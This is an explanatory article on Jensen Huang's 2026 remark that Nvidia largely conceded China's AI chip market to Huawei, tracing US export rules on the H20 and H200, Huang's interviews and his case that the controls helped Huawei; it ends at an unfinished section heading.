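# Jensen Huang's claim that Nvidia has largely ceded China's AI chip market to Huawei

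## AI chips, Nvidia, Huawei and the US export rules

The American company Nvidia designs the processors that much of the world uses to train and run artificial intelligence. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones, designs the main Chinese alternative. In 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and then its chief executive, said that his company had largely ceded China's AI chip market to Huawei. He also said that US export controls, which forbid the sale of listed technology to certain countries or buyers or require a government licence for it, had hastened China's drive to make its own chips. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026).

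Huang's claim is about both China's AI chip market and US export policy. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022 for national security reasons, and it has changed the restrictions almost every year. Both parts of the claim depend on which chips Nvidia could sell to China at each point and how good those chips were.

### What an AI accelerator does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running it consists mostly of multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the results. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do many thousands of these multiplications and additions at once, whereas an ordinary processor works through a varied list of instructions. Nvidia developed its accelerators from its graphics processing units, or GPUs, and they are still called GPUs. People in the field call the amount of calculation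 available to them compute. They need it for training, which sets a model's weights by passing enormous quantities of data through it, and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

Fast arithmetic is of little use if the processor has to wait for data. To generate each word or piece of a word, a chip running a conventional language model has to read nearly all of the model's weights from memory. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion weights, which fill 70 gigabytes (GB) when stored at one byte each. Nvidia's H100, its leading accelerator of 2022, can read 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second from memory, according to Nvidia's datasheet, so one pass through the weights takes about 21 milliseconds however fast the processor is. The H200, a later version, has the same arithmetic speed but reads 4.8 TB per second, which cuts this to about 15 milliseconds.

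Memory capacity also matters. The H100 holds 80 GB, which leaves about 10 GB beside the weights for the working data the model keeps on each conversation. The H200 holds 141 GB and leaves about 71 GB, so it can serve more requests in a single pass. In Nvidia's own test on this model, the H200 handled 32 requests at a time, compared with the H100's eight, and produced 1.9 times as much output. Nvidia chose the test conditions, but *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a profile by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the same explanation, that the H100 runs out of memory first on long texts.

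The component responsible is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. A country that can make good processors but not enough HBM cannot make many good accelerators. The links between chips also matter, because a large model does not fit on one accelerator. Operators divide the work among hundreds or thousands of accelerators, which spend part of their time exchanging results.

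Software also makes it harder to switch away from Nvidia. Most AI programs run on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Nvidia has spent years building more software on top of it for particular industries. A firm that switches to another maker's chips has to rewrite or retune its code, find engineers who know the new tools, and put up with bugs that CUDA's users fixed long ago. Nvidia treats developers' reliance on CUDA as a commercial asset that it could lose. In the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* of its annual report for the year to January 2026, the company warned investors that open-source AI depends on developer adoption and could reduce demand for Nvidia's products if developers deploy it on competitors' platforms.

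Besides chips, Nvidia sells complete computing systems and the networking that connects them. One current liquid-cooled system combines 72 Blackwell-generation accelerators with 36 general-purpose processors. Earlier generations, Ampere (the A100) and Hopper (the H100, H200 and H20), matter more for China because the US export rules have mostly been about them. Nvidia designs its chips and pays contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them.

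Huawei sells a line of accelerators called Ascend, and large clusters that combine thousands of them. Unlike Nvidia, it has had to rely on semiconductors made in China, because the United States has cut it off since 2019 from some of the most powerful chips and chipmaking machinery, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press report.

### How the US rules measure a chip

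American officials needed a number that would separate chips worth controlling from the rest. The one they use is total processing performance (TPP). The definition stands in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

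MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because chipmakers conventionally count each step as two operations. One can therefore calculate the total by multiplying the trillions of operations per second on a datasheet (TOPS, or TFLOPS for numbers with decimal points) by the bit length, which measures the precision of the numbers. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher or lower just because its maker quotes a different precision. In the Bureau's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If different precisions give different totals, the highest counts.

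The H20 is the chip that Nvidia weakened to fit the rules of 2023. It performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits, according to specifications that TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* published. Either figure gives the same answer:

296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H200 needs one more step. Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but a footnote, which Advanced HPC's *NVIDIA H200 Tensor Core GPU* reproduces, marks the figure "with sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut that skips zeros in suitably prepared data and doubles the headline speed. The Bureau counts only dense calculation, without the shortcut, so the figure has to be halved to 1,979:

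1,979 × 8 = 15,832

By this measure, the H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the H20. If the figure were not halved, the H200 would score 31,664 and exceed the limit that the United States set in January 2026 to allow its export.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
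| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |

TPP does not measure memory. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance, but it has more memory and higher memory bandwidth. It is therefore poor for training but respectable for inference, and its usefulness for inference became the reason for controlling its export in 2025.

### The rules from 2022 to 2024

The first US export restrictions on Nvidia came in August 2022 and covered its A100 and H100 chips, according to a summary of the company's annual report on longform.social. General rules issued on 7 October 2022 required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. They also restricted chipmaking equipment and the help Americans could give to Chinese chip production. To justify the rules, the Commerce Department argued in the Federal Register (2023) that China wanted advanced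 chips and supercomputers to build AI models that would help it overtake the United States and its allies in military strength.

Under the 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence only if it passed both a limit on processing power (4,800, measured by a forerunner of TPP) and a limit on the speed of its links to other chips (600 GB per second). Nvidia made versions of its chips with the same processing power but slower links. The A800 was an A100 with links that ran at 400 GB per second, according to Guru3D, and the H800 was the equivalent version of the H100. Nvidia could legally sell both in China. Chinese firms lost little by buying them, because slower links hurt most when a job is spread over very many chips, and engineers can work around part of the loss.

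In October 2023 the Bureau closed that route by dropping link speed as a test, as the National Law Review noted. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own to require a licence. Export Compliance Daily quoted the Bureau as saying it made the change because chips below the old limits were still useful for training.

It also limited performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, to stop buyers from getting around the controls with a larger number of smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density reached 5.92, and a lower tier of control began at a density of 3.2, or at 1.6 for chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more. A maker could still sell a modest chip to China, but only if the chip's area was large relative to its performance, which makes it expensive to assemble a large amount of computing power.

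Nvidia designed the H20 closely around these thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400. Because that is also above 1,600, its density had to stay below 3.2, which requires an area of more than 740 square millimetres. The full-size Hopper chip measures 814 square millimetres, and at that size the H20's density is about 2.9. Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give the H20 links of 900 GB per second, as fast as the H200's, whereas it had limited the A800's to 400. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* put the H20's price at around $12,000.

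Two later measures were aimed more at China's own chip production than at Nvidia's sales. In December 2024 the United States began to control exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately, as part of a set of rules meant to slow China's production of advanced chips with military uses. The control covers memory that moves more than 2 GB per second for each square millimetre of its package. It does not apply to HBM already mounted beside a processor, so an H20 could still enter China with 96 GB of HBM, while a Chinese chipmaker could not freely import the same memory.

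In January 2025 the Bureau tightened its rules for factories that make chips to other firms' designs. These factories must now presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance with an approved designer's datasheet or evidence that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, so a Chinese designer can no longer get accelerators made abroad simply by describing them as something else.

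### The H20: licence requirement and partial reopening

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. The order, which Nvidia described in a regulatory filing, also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, neither of which is part of TPP. The government's reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Five days later officials told Nvidia that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future", according to the filing as quoted by TipRanks.

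Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China and could not easily sell the stock elsewhere, so it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, less than the $5.5 billion it had first expected. Nvidia (2025) reported that in the quarter to 27 April it sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips before the order and could not ship a further $2.5 billion. If it had shipped them, the H20 would have brought in about 17% of that quarter's data centre revenue. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

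In July the government said it would license the H20 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. In August President Trump said the government would take 15% of the proceeds, and licences were granted for some customers that month. According to Nvidia's annual report, sales under those licences brought in about $60 million, just over 1% of what the H20 had earned in the few months before the April order. By then Beijing had begun to discourage purchases, so American licensing was no longer the only obstacle.

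Nvidia's sales figures by country are based on billing addresses, which show where invoices go and are weak evidence of where chips end up. Fortune (2025) reported that sales billed to China fell to $2.8 billion in the quarter to July 2025, from $3.7 billion a year earlier. Over the same year, sales billed to Singapore rose by 80% to $10.1 billion, although Nvidia said that it almost always shipped those products elsewhere and that 99% of the controlled data centre computing revenue billed there came from US-based customers.

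### The H200: a 25% cut and case-by-case licences

In a larger change, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that its American rival AMD could sell a comparable chip, the MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. Nusca (2026) reports in *What Nvidia's CEO told Fortune about China* that Huang had lobbied for access for months and had met Trump days before the announcement. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

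The Bureau put the decision into law on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then it had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that applicants should expect a refusal. It now considers them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second. The bandwidth limit partly closes the gap that the H20 had exposed in the TPP measure.

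The conditions are heavy. An exporter must certify that:

- sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States;
- the buyer screens its own customers, to keep barred parties from using the chips over a network;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment before export.

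The testing requirement also gives the government a way to collect its money. The chips are made in Asia and have to enter the United States for inspection, and they incur a 25% tariff on entry.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and it presented the conditions as a way to keep China's computing capabilities from overtaking those of the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, said in the Bureau's press release that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The government had withheld chips of this class on national security grounds in 2022, and by 2026 it was citing the same grounds for selling some of them. The rules still bar sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and the presumption of denial still applies to Chinese-owned companies that want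 the chips in another country.

Licences led to few sales. Nvidia received one in February 2026 for small amounts of the H200, but stated in its annual report that it had earned no revenue from the programme and did not know whether China would allow the imports. By May the Bureau had approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell to Chinese buyers, according to records that a House committee released in November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Every entry was marked "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

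### What China was worth to Nvidia

Before the 2023 rules took effect, China was one of Nvidia's largest markets. Colette Kress, the company's chief financial officer, told investors in November 2023 that China and the other destinations affected by the new rules had consistently supplied about 20 to 25% of data centre revenue in recent quarters. China made up most of that, or roughly a fifth of data centre revenue. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, a separate measure, was far higher.

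Nvidia has left China out of its revenue forecasts since August 2025 and, as Nusca reports, cites regulatory uncertainty in both countries. Its outlook a year later still assumed no data centre computing revenue from China (Nvidia, 2026). Even so, its data centre revenue grew from $39.1 billion in the quarter of the H20 order to $89.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026.

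## What Huang said, and how it fits Trump's visit to Beijing

Huang told CNBC's Sara Eisen on or about 20 May 2026, "We've really largely conceded that market to them," referring to China's AI chip market and Huawei. Nvidia published its quarterly results on 20 May, and the technology site Wccftech had an article about the interview up by 2:30 a.m. New York time on 21 May. CNBC's written account, republished by Ubirata Online, and eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) quote the sentence identically.

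By "them", Huang meant China's chip industry as a whole, including Huawei. He had just told Eisen that Huawei was very strong, that it had had a record year and would very likely have an extraordinary one next, and that China's other chip companies were doing well too, "because we've evacuated that market". CNBC shortened this to a concession to Huawei, and most later accounts have followed it. The shorter version is reasonable because Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier, but it leaves out the other companies.

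CNBC's article quotes Huang as saying that Chinese chipmakers are prospering because Nvidia has left. Summaries usually also credit him with saying that export controls sped up China's drive to make its own chips, but in the article that claim is the reporter's. eWeek went further and wrote that Huang had described the move to domestic chips as a direct consequence of Washington's limits. He has said similar things on other occasions, so the attribution is not unfair, but the May quotation alone does not support it.

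He spoke on the day Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $81.62 billion, up 85% from $44.06 billion a year earlier, and announced an $80 billion share buyback and a higher dividend. He therefore had no poor results to excuse when he conceded the market.

Huang's May remark circulated again in October 2026, often with "ceded" in place of "conceded", when Reuters reported on a study it had seen by the market research firm IDC. The study covered the first half of 2026 and put Nvidia's share of China's data centre accelerator market at 34% and Huawei's at 28%, measured by chips shipped. The same figures appear in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed the Reuters story in *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026), adding as background that Huang had repeatedly blamed US policy for forcing Nvidia to hand a $50 billion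 Chinese market to Huawei. It mentioned no new interview, so the statement to date and test is the one from May.

### From 95% to zero

By then Huang had been saying something similar for more than seven months. In early October 2025, at an event held by the trading firm Citadel Securities in New York (All About Industries), he said that Nvidia had gone from 95% of the Chinese market to 0%. "I can't imagine any policymaker thinking that that's a good idea," he added, as Ma (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*. By November he was also warning that it would be "foolish to underestimate" China and Huawei's competitive spirit, according to TipRanks' *Nvidia's (NVDA) Jensen Huang Says Ignoring Huawei Is 'Foolish'*.

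In spring 2026 Huang gave an interview to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group concerned with America's long-term competitiveness. He said that Nvidia had "now dropped to zero" in China and that American policy had "already largely backfired", though he allowed that it might have made sense when it began. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* reports that he also said conceding a market of China's size probably made little strategic sense. He was describing what American policy had done. When he used "concede" again on CNBC in May, he said "we" had done it, meaning Nvidia.

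Huang's figure of zero is hard to take literally. He gave his spring interview during a half-year in which IDC still counted Nvidia as the largest single supplier, with 34% of chips shipped. IDC did not say which products made up that share, so its figure and Huang's may not describe the same thing. Zero fits Nvidia's forecast of revenue from AI chip sales to China much better than it fits the number of Nvidia chips arriving there. Huang is also the source of the 95% figure for Nvidia's share before the controls shut it out, which he repeated in an Associated Press interview carried by ABC News in June.

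Huang supported some limits on chip sales to China. At the Milken Institute Global Conference in Los Angeles at the start of May, he said that China should not have Nvidia's latest chips and that the United States should have "the first, the most and the best", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026). He wanted to sell China the H200, which was a generation or more behind.

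Huang also made two statements in May that are hard to reconcile. In an interview quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*, he said that China did not need Nvidia's chips because it had "all the chips they need". He said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and had begun to export its technology and compete with American companies abroad. Yet he told Eisen that demand in China was "quite large" and that Nvidia would be more than delighted to serve it.

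The two can be reconciled. In the Fox Business interview, Huang went on to speak of China's ability to secure technology "for their national security reasons", and he called that supply more than ample. He may have meant that the Chinese state and military could already get the chips they wanted. If so, withholding Nvidia's chips would do little for American security, even though Chinese internet companies could still want many more chips than Huawei could deliver. That position is coherent, but it is more modest than the headline claim, and Huang did little to distinguish them.

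### The October 2026 interviews

In mid-October Huang told Fortune that the opportunity in China was "large and growing", like the AI market everywhere else, and that Nvidia "could be of great service" there. He was much less optimistic when asked whether sales would pick up. He expected a "natural tension" between Washington and Beijing to last a long time, Nusca reports, and said Nvidia would continue to give shareholders no guidance on China.

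He also spoke to Emily Chang of Bloomberg that month. Bloomberg released the footage on 9 November, after the allegations about him had become public, and Carbonaro (2026) quoted it in *Jensen Huang's defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair*. Huang said he had done his best to tell American policymakers how important the Chinese market was. He said, "I think we made a mistake," and called the mistake "hard to unwind". He argued that China was a competitor and not an enemy, that it had more AI researchers than any other country, and that anyone who cared about AI safety would have to talk to them.

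Huang can concede China's AI chip market and still call it a large and growing opportunity because the opportunity is what Chinese customers would like to buy, while the concession is about what Nvidia expects to sell them. He had already spoken of large demand and a lost market within a few sentences of each other in the CNBC interview, so his October remarks to Fortune were not a change of mind.

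Huang's forecasts grew gloomier between March and October. In March he said that Nvidia had US clearance to ship to "many customers" in China and was restarting H200 production. On 18 May he thought the market would open "over time". Two days later he told investors to expect nothing, and by October he spoke of a long tension and a mistake that would be hard to reverse. His "largely conceded" remark came partway through this change. He could still have hoped to return to the market when he made it, but he gave little sign in the October interviews that he expected to do so soon.

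Huang told Bloomberg that the United States should have made sure that Nvidia served China "for as long as we can". He sounds as if he expected Nvidia to lose access some day whatever Washington did. If so, he was complaining that the export controls hastened the loss, which is a weaker charge than saying they caused it.

Nvidia also didn't need Chinese orders to keep its suppliers busy. Huang said in May that the industry would have a hard time keeping up with the AI build-out for at least a decade. In an October podcast, which the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 summarised in *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息？* (2026), he said that everything was in short supply, that orders were rising every week, and that customers were getting far less than they had asked for. The $50 billion at which he has valued the Chinese opportunity is still a large sum. If that is a yearly figure, it comes to about 15% of four quarters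 at the May rate. But Nvidia could do without it in 2026, which helps explain how Huang could talk so calmly about losing China.

### Chips at the Beijing summit

The CNBC interview came less than a week after Trump's talks with Xi Jinping in Beijing. Huang was a last-minute addition to the group of American business leaders who went with Trump. Eastland, Ludlow and Bass report in *China to open market to AI chips from US, Nvidia CEO says* that his presence led investors and those in Washington who favor a hard line on China to wonder whether Nvidia was about to get its breakthrough.

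The breakthrough they had in mind had to come from Beijing. The US Commerce Department had already licensed H200 sales, and Reuters reported during the week of the summit that the department had cleared buyers including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Nvidia had received orders after Huang's announcement in March, but that the Chinese companies later said they could not go through with them. Chinese officials were holding up the purchases, partly because they wanted China to supply its own semiconductors and partly to help Huawei and other domestic firms.

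Trump and a US trade official gave different accounts of what the two governments said about chips, but they can both be true. On 15 May, on the flight home, Trump told reporters that the H200 "did come up, and I think something could happen on that", but gave no details. He also said that China had not approved purchases "because they chose not to, they want to develop their own". The trade official said that chip export controls had not been part of the talks. Those controls are American rules, and they already allowed the H200. Trump appears to have been talking about whether Beijing would let its companies take delivery, which was still unresolved.

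This account of Beijing's reasons comes from Trump, and Huang could add little to it. He said he had not raised the H200 directly with Chinese officials, though he acknowledged that the subject had come up between the two sides. On 18 May he told Bloomberg Television that it was up to Beijing to decide how much to protect its home market, and that he looked forward to the leaders' decision.

On 20 May there was still no decision, and Huang told CNBC that in every forecast and every conversation he had told investors to "expect nothing" from China. On that day's earnings call, Kress, the finance chief, confirmed that, as at the time of the annual report, the H200 licences had brought in no revenue and Nvidia was leaving Chinese data centre computing out of its outlook.

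Monday's optimism and Wednesday's "nothing" conflict less than they seem to, because "over time" sets no date, while a quarterly outlook covers three months. Nvidia also had good reason to be careful. It had written off $4.5 billion over the H20 a year earlier, and its Chinese customers had then backed out of their H200 orders.

### Report, lobbying or signal

The simplest explanation of "largely conceded" is that Huang was reporting lost sales, and there is good evidence for it. Kress told investors much the same thing that day, when misleading them could have violated American securities law. Nvidia had left China out of its forecasts since the previous August. Apart from the word "conceded", nothing in the interview went beyond what the company was already telling shareholders.

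The verb matters, though, because conceding or evacuating a market is something a company does, and Nvidia had not decided to leave China. It had obtained licences, taken orders and prepared to restart production, and then its customers told it that they could not buy. Huang describes Chinese firms as filling a gap left by an American withdrawal, which omits Beijing's part in keeping Nvidia out. He had described that part frankly two days earlier.

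Huang's earlier statements give some support to the idea that he was putting pressure on Washington. In New York in October 2025, and again in the spring to a group that works on American strategy, he described Nvidia's collapse in China and drew a lesson for policymakers. Between those appearances he lobbied Trump to allow H200 sales to China, and Trump agreed. But lobbying explains the May interview less well. Washington had already granted the licences Huang had asked for, and he had just said in public that China should not have the newest chips. Another concession from Trump would not have made Chinese officials let in any H200s. Huang also did not need CNBC to reach Trump, since the two had just travelled to Beijing together. He may have wanted to protect the H200 policy from its critics in Congress, or to make it easier to win approval for a later chip, but nothing he said shows either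 aim.

Huang may have been speaking to Beijing, but his message would have been a strange way to seek access to China's market. The timing suggests Beijing was his audience, since the decision was now China's and he had just returned from the summit. He also praised Huawei, recalled Nvidia's thirty years in the country and said how glad the company would be to serve it again. An official worried about China's young chip industry might be reassured to hear the market leader admit defeat. But if China's chipmakers are flourishing and the country has all the chips it needs, Beijing has every reason to leave things as they are. Someone seeking access would more naturally have stressed what Chinese AI companies lacked without Nvidia. Huang came closer to that in October, when he told Fortune that compute was important to China's economy.

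The allegations of November 2026 have led some people to look for another motive for Huang's advocacy. The New York Times reported that US officials had concluded that a woman with whom Huang had an affair was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang has admitted the affair, Nvidia opened an inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him, and China's foreign ministry called the reporting unsubstantiated. Catherine Thorbecke argued in *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (The Straits Times, 2026) that ordinary self-interest, with billions of dollars at stake, used to explain his advocacy easily but now did so less comfortably.

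Commercial self-interest still seems enough to explain Huang's May remark. He had pushed for access to China ever since the first export controls of 2022, while the earliest photographs of the two together that Fortune mentions date from June 2024. It is not clear how long the relationship lasted, so the dates don't prove much. More importantly, Kress's account of the missing revenue does not depend on Huang's motives. Even Elizabeth Warren, one of his harshest critics in the Senate, described a commercial motive when she accused him in December of endangering national security to raise Nvidia's profits.

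On balance, Huang was accurately describing what Nvidia expected to sell, using language from a long campaign against the export controls. He may also have meant the remark for Beijing, but almost the only evidence for that is its timing.

### The November meeting

Trump saw Xi again in November, when China hosted the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Huang had resigned on 12 November and was back as chief executive by the 24th. Trump welcomed his return on CNBC, saying he had "just left President Xi" and that Xi had called Huang the most brilliant person in the world at his business, according to the transcript in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). The compliment is secondhand, and it praised Huang as a chip designer. Chinese officials could admire Nvidia's products and still want Chinese companies to buy Huawei's,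 as they had in May.

If the two leaders reached any understanding about the H200, it had not softened American policy by early December. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* on 4 December that the United States had tightened its chip policy since Huang's departure, with a new interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security and more legislation on the way. They concluded that "the status quo is not coming back," even with Huang in his old job. They added that suppliers and investors were holding back from anything connected with China.

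The debate in Washington had also changed. In May, when Huang told investors to expect nothing from China, the open question was whether China would accept chips that the United States was willing to sell. On 3 December, members of both parties on the Senate Banking Committee questioned him about advanced Nvidia chips smuggled into China and about the company's sales to Megaspeed, a firm based in Singapore. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the chairman, the Republican Tim Scott, opened the hearing with the words "our national security was jeopardized".

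## Huang's position: the controls helped Huawei

Huang accepts that China should not have Nvidia's newest chips, so his objection to the export controls is narrower than it often sounds. He thinks American officials are wrong to assume that a Chinese company will go without chips when they refuse a sale. He expects the company to buy from Huawei instead, and he believes enough of these sales will eventually let Huawei compete with Nvidia worldwide.

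Huang made the case at greatest length in April 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel said he was undecided about selling chips to China but argued for the controls to test Huang. Huang had given an earlier version to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). He also discussed it twice with Ben Thompson, the analyst who writes the newsletter Stratechery, in *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025) and *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026).

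### How a refused sale could end in a Chinese export

In May 2025, a month after the order that stopped H20 sales, Huang told Stratechery that anyone who expected the ban to cut off China's work on AI was "deeply uninformed". China has engineers, electricity and factories, and he thinks it can use a surplus of one to make up for a shortage of another. An American data centre that is short of power needs chips that do the most calculation per watt, but a Chinese one with power to spare can run older chips in larger numbers. When Patel said that Huawei's 910C, an Ascend chip, had between a third and a half of the H200's performance, Huang replied that Chinese firms "use twice as many".

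Huang says Chinese buyers prefer Nvidia's chips because they are better and easier to program. But he argues that buyers who are refused those chips will go to another supplier, because "in the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have."

Those purchases help pay for Huawei's next chips. Designing an accelerator and writing its software costs about the same whether a company sells ten thousand or a million, so a large home market without Nvidia lets Huawei spread the cost over more chips and plan the next generation with more confidence. Huang points to Huawei's record year and to the five or six Chinese AI chip companies that had gone public by March 2026. He also told the CSIS audience that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30%, and that at those rates it "doesn't take long to catch up".

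The arithmetic is easy to check. Patel cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth of the computing power that the United States had. Suppose that the smaller industry doubles each year and the larger one grows by 25%. The smaller one then gains on its rival by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 a year, and draws level after:

ln 10 ÷ ln 1.6 ≈ 4.9 years

Huang is right that this is not long. But Chinese output would have to grow about thirtyfold in that time, and he gave no figures to show that output had been doubling.

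Huang worries more about the controls' effect on software than about their effect on Huawei's income. He told Thompson in 2025 that as more of a company's chips are used, more developers write for them, which improves the programs and leads to more chip sales. CUDA has benefited from this cycle for two decades. When a Chinese company has to buy Huawei's Ascend chips instead, its engineers start doing that work for Huawei. They find bugs, write the small programs that carry out each calculation efficiently, and teach new hires.

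They may also design their models around Huawei's hardware. A team that picks its number formats and divides up the computation to suit Ascend may produce a model that runs less well on Nvidia's chips. Huang's example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models he and many others admire. He told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei's chips first.

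Huang usually supports the software point by saying that China has half of the world's AI researchers or developers, but he uses the figure loosely. He told Patel that half of AI developers are in China. In 2025 he told Thompson that half of AI researchers are Chinese, and went on to say how many of them work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers at those companies do not improve Huawei's software, so the relevant number is how many work in China, which is smaller than the number who are Chinese.

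Chinese AI models could then help Huawei export its chips. Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, so anyone can download the weights and run them. A business in the Middle East or Africa that uses one will want chips that run it well straight away. If those chips are Ascends, Huawei has a reason to set up there, and local developers begin to learn its tools. Huang expects China to promote its chips and models together through an AI version of the Belt and Road, its programme of building infrastructure abroad.

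Huang cites Huawei's telecommunications business as a precedent. He says that when policy shut Huawei out of other markets, it had a billion Chinese phone users to itself, grew large by serving them, and then exported its 5G network equipment. He also told Patel that policies like the chip controls had driven the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world. That second claim is doubtful, because Lucent, the biggest American maker of network equipment, merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, long before Washington cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019. Huawei's 5G business shows that the company can turn success at home into exports, but American export controls do not explain why the United States had so little equipment to compete with it.

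In Huang's account, the United States ends up losing money, influence and some insight into Chinese AI. He put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year in 2025, and said the H20 ban alone had cost Nvidia $15 billion in sales and the American government perhaps $3 billion in tax. Other countries would build on Chinese standards. American engineers can study and use Chinese open models today because the models run on Nvidia's chips, but future models would be suited to another company's chips. Huang said it would be "extremely foolish" to end up with open models that ran only on foreign hardware and closed ones that ran on American hardware.

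Lost revenue is the weakest part of Huang's case in 2026, because chips are so scarce that other customers buy most of what China would have bought. The shortage does less to weaken his concern about losing influence, because that influence does not depend on this year's sales.

### The five-layer cake

Huang describes AI as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Infrastructure includes the land, buildings, finance and software that turn chips into a working data centre. At CSIS in December 2025, he compared the United States and China layer by layer, from the bottom up.

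| Layer | Huang's comparison in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Energy | China has about twice as much as the United States, and its supply is growing fast |
| Chips | The United States is several generations ahead |
| Infrastructure | China builds much faster; an American data centre takes about three years |
| Models | The best American models are about six months ahead, but China leads in open models |
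| Applications | About 80% of Chinese people expect AI to do more good than harm; Americans are the other way round |

Huang uses the comparison to argue that no single contest settles the AI race. A country could have the best chatbot and still fall behind because it lacked electricity or its companies were slow to use its laboratories' inventions. He thinks applications matter most, since whoever puts a technology to work first gains the most from it. He often points out that America overtook Britain in using electricity.

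He also uses the cake to argue that the controls make chip companies give up a market so that American model companies face weaker Chinese rivals. He asked Patel why one layer should give up business for another's advantage. In March he told Thompson that it would be "a terrible mistake" to try to win with all the layers as a bundle. He wants each layer to compete for customers on its own, which for Nvidia means selling to Chinese companies whose models compete with those of its American customers.

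The cake is a good reminder that export policy affects more than the makers of models, but it doesn't settle the dispute because it gives no way to weigh a gain in one layer against a loss in another. Suppose sales of the H200 kept Chinese developers on CUDA but shortened the American lead in models from six months to three. The United States would gain in the chip layer and lose in the model layer, and someone would still have to decide which mattered more. Huang himself says the United States is furthest ahead in chips. He concludes that it should sell them, while supporters of the controls think that lead is the best reason to hold them back.

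### Patel's objections

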